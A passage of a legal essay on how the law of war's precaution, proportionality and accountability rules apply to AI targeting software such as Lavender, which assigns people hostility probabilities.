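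Voss's demands also partly answer Dorsey and Moffett's objection, because a commander who sees the sources and the alternatives can still exercise judgment. A reasonable rule for hostility labels would allow a commander to call off an attack because of a low number and to ask questions in response to any number, but never to accept a high number in place of reasons.

### Precautions built into the software

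Lawyers who write about decision-support software have mostly focused on the operator who approves its suggestions. Wolf argues that the duty in Article 57 starts much earlier, because mistakes at any stage can lead to an attack on a civilian. Lawyers first decide which class of people may be targeted. The force then chooses a method for sorting people into that class and the features to sort them by. After the software and its operator have sorted people, someone still has to find the right person, and a mistake at that stage can send a bomb to the wrong house even if the sorting was correct.

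Soldiers are targets because they belong to the armed forces. Even a uniform is only a proxy for that membership, though in many wars it is a very good one. Where fighters wear no uniform, software has to combine many weak proxies into a stronger one.

Wolf's first step is to measure how often people flagged by the software are harmless. Other decisions depend on this figure, because Article 57 requires only feasible precautions. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. Suppose that better features would halve the mistakes but delay the system's use. If 200 of every 1,000 flagged people are harmless, the improvement spares 100 of them, and if 10 are, it spares 5. The law might require a force to accept the delay in the first case but not in the second. A force cannot make this comparison without measuring its errors. If an extremely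 high share of flagged people were harmless and operators didn't correct the mistakes, using the system might amount to an indiscriminate attack.

Choosing the threshold is also a precaution. Wolf imagines that people who show every feature are 99 percent likely to be members of an armed group, but that only half of the real members show every feature. Lowering the threshold to include people who show most of the features would identify more members but also mislabel more civilians. On this analysis, moving the threshold is a legal decision that requires weighing both effects. A commander may consider the military disadvantage of having too few targets, but that can't be the only consideration.

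The operator can help most by checking information that the software has not used. Suppose a list of 1,000 names is 90 percent accurate, and an extra check catches half of the mistakes but also rejects 5 percent of the real members. The check removes 50 civilians and 45 members, leaving a list that is about 94 percent accurate. Reviewing the same data to judge whether the result seems right is less promising. Wolf thinks the success of such a review would depend on how much time and training operators have and on whether they can understand the system.

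Wolf's proposals rely on a force being able to measure the error rate, but for many systems it may have only a rough guess. The cautious course is then to treat the label as a reason to start verifying a person's status, not as part of the verification.

### A rating is not a legal finding

Andersin argues that Lavender's output does not determine anyone's status under the law of war, so the people who rely on it must make a separate legal assessment. The software measures only how closely people resemble known militants. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities depends on the particular act, its circumstances and the person's intentions. Andersin considers this a qualitative question that programmers could not easily translate into code.

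Lawyers, intelligence officers and operations staff reportedly review the Israeli military's targets in a "target room". They could supply the missing assessment, but only if they see the evidence behind a rating as well as the name. The Israeli officers' accounts of 20-second checks make it doubtful that this happened for junior militants, though the military says analysts examine each target independently.

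Andersin also considers it unlikely to be lawful to bomb a whole family without first verifying whether each member is taking a direct part in hostilities. This slightly overstates the rules on who may be a target, which don't require everyone near a lawful target to be one as well. A separate test, proportionality, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A doubtful rating affects that test too. If a man is only 59 percent likely to be a militant, the expected advantage of killing him is 41 percent lower than if he certainly were one, while the danger to his family is the same.

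### Who answers for a bad label

A displayed percentage matters legally because the lawfulness of a decision depends on the information available at the time, which includes the percentage. No treaty gives the percentage legal effect by itself, but a commander who has seen "59 percent" can't credibly claim afterwards to have had no doubt. Together with the duty to verify, the display therefore creates a practical obligation to investigate as far as is feasible. A 90 percent label also creates such an obligation, although a force with few drones could more easily justify using them on the 59 percent cases first.

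A system's design can make that obligation impossible to meet. The analyst in Airwars' fictional kill chain has three minutes to decide how to respond to a score of seven and no way to ask for more time. It would be unfair to blame the analyst for skipping a check that the software did not allow. If Wolf is right that the duty covers every stage, the people who set the timer should have to explain why a longer check was not feasible.

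The number can also serve as evidence in a later inquiry if the system keeps the inputs, the software version and a record of what the operator saw. Andersin points out that users and developers often can't trace an AI recommendation to its causes, which makes war crimes harder to investigate. Investigators who had only a log entry reading "59 percent, approved" could tell that there was doubt, but not whether anyone could have resolved it.

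One bad outcome is weak evidence about a label's calibration, but a series of cases can provide stronger evidence. If the labels are well calibrated, investigators who establish the truth about 200 people labeled 90 percent likely to be hostile should find that about 20 were harmless, and chance could not explain a finding of 60.

If such records are kept, a military that expects an inquiry may prefer a display that shows a red diamond without a probability, so that the records contain no evidence of doubt. The duty to verify would remain, but a breach would be harder to prove. Requiring the software to log the probability, whether or not the operator sees it, would remove this incentive.

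Responsibility for a badly calibrated label depends on who knew about the problem. Dorsey and Moffett write in Articles of War that relying on AI does not absolve commanders. But under Britain's manual, a commander who makes reasonable efforts to gather intelligence and concludes in good faith that a target is military has not automatically broken the law if it turns out to be civilian. An honest mistake is also not enough to make an attack a war crime.

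Suppose tests in similar terrain show that people the software labels 90 percent likely to be hostile are hostile only 60 percent of the time. A commander who receives those results and issues the software without a warning acts unreasonably, though an analyst who then trusts a 90 percent label may be acting reasonably. Analysts who were warned and still trust the label share the fault. If nobody tested the software, the people who chose to use it for targeting are mainly at fault.

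The developer is harder to hold responsible under these rules. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer who trained a classifier two years earlier did neither. The company might be liable under a contract or domestic law, but probably not under the law of targeting. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, however, a state that is party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it, even when no individual is guilty of a crime.
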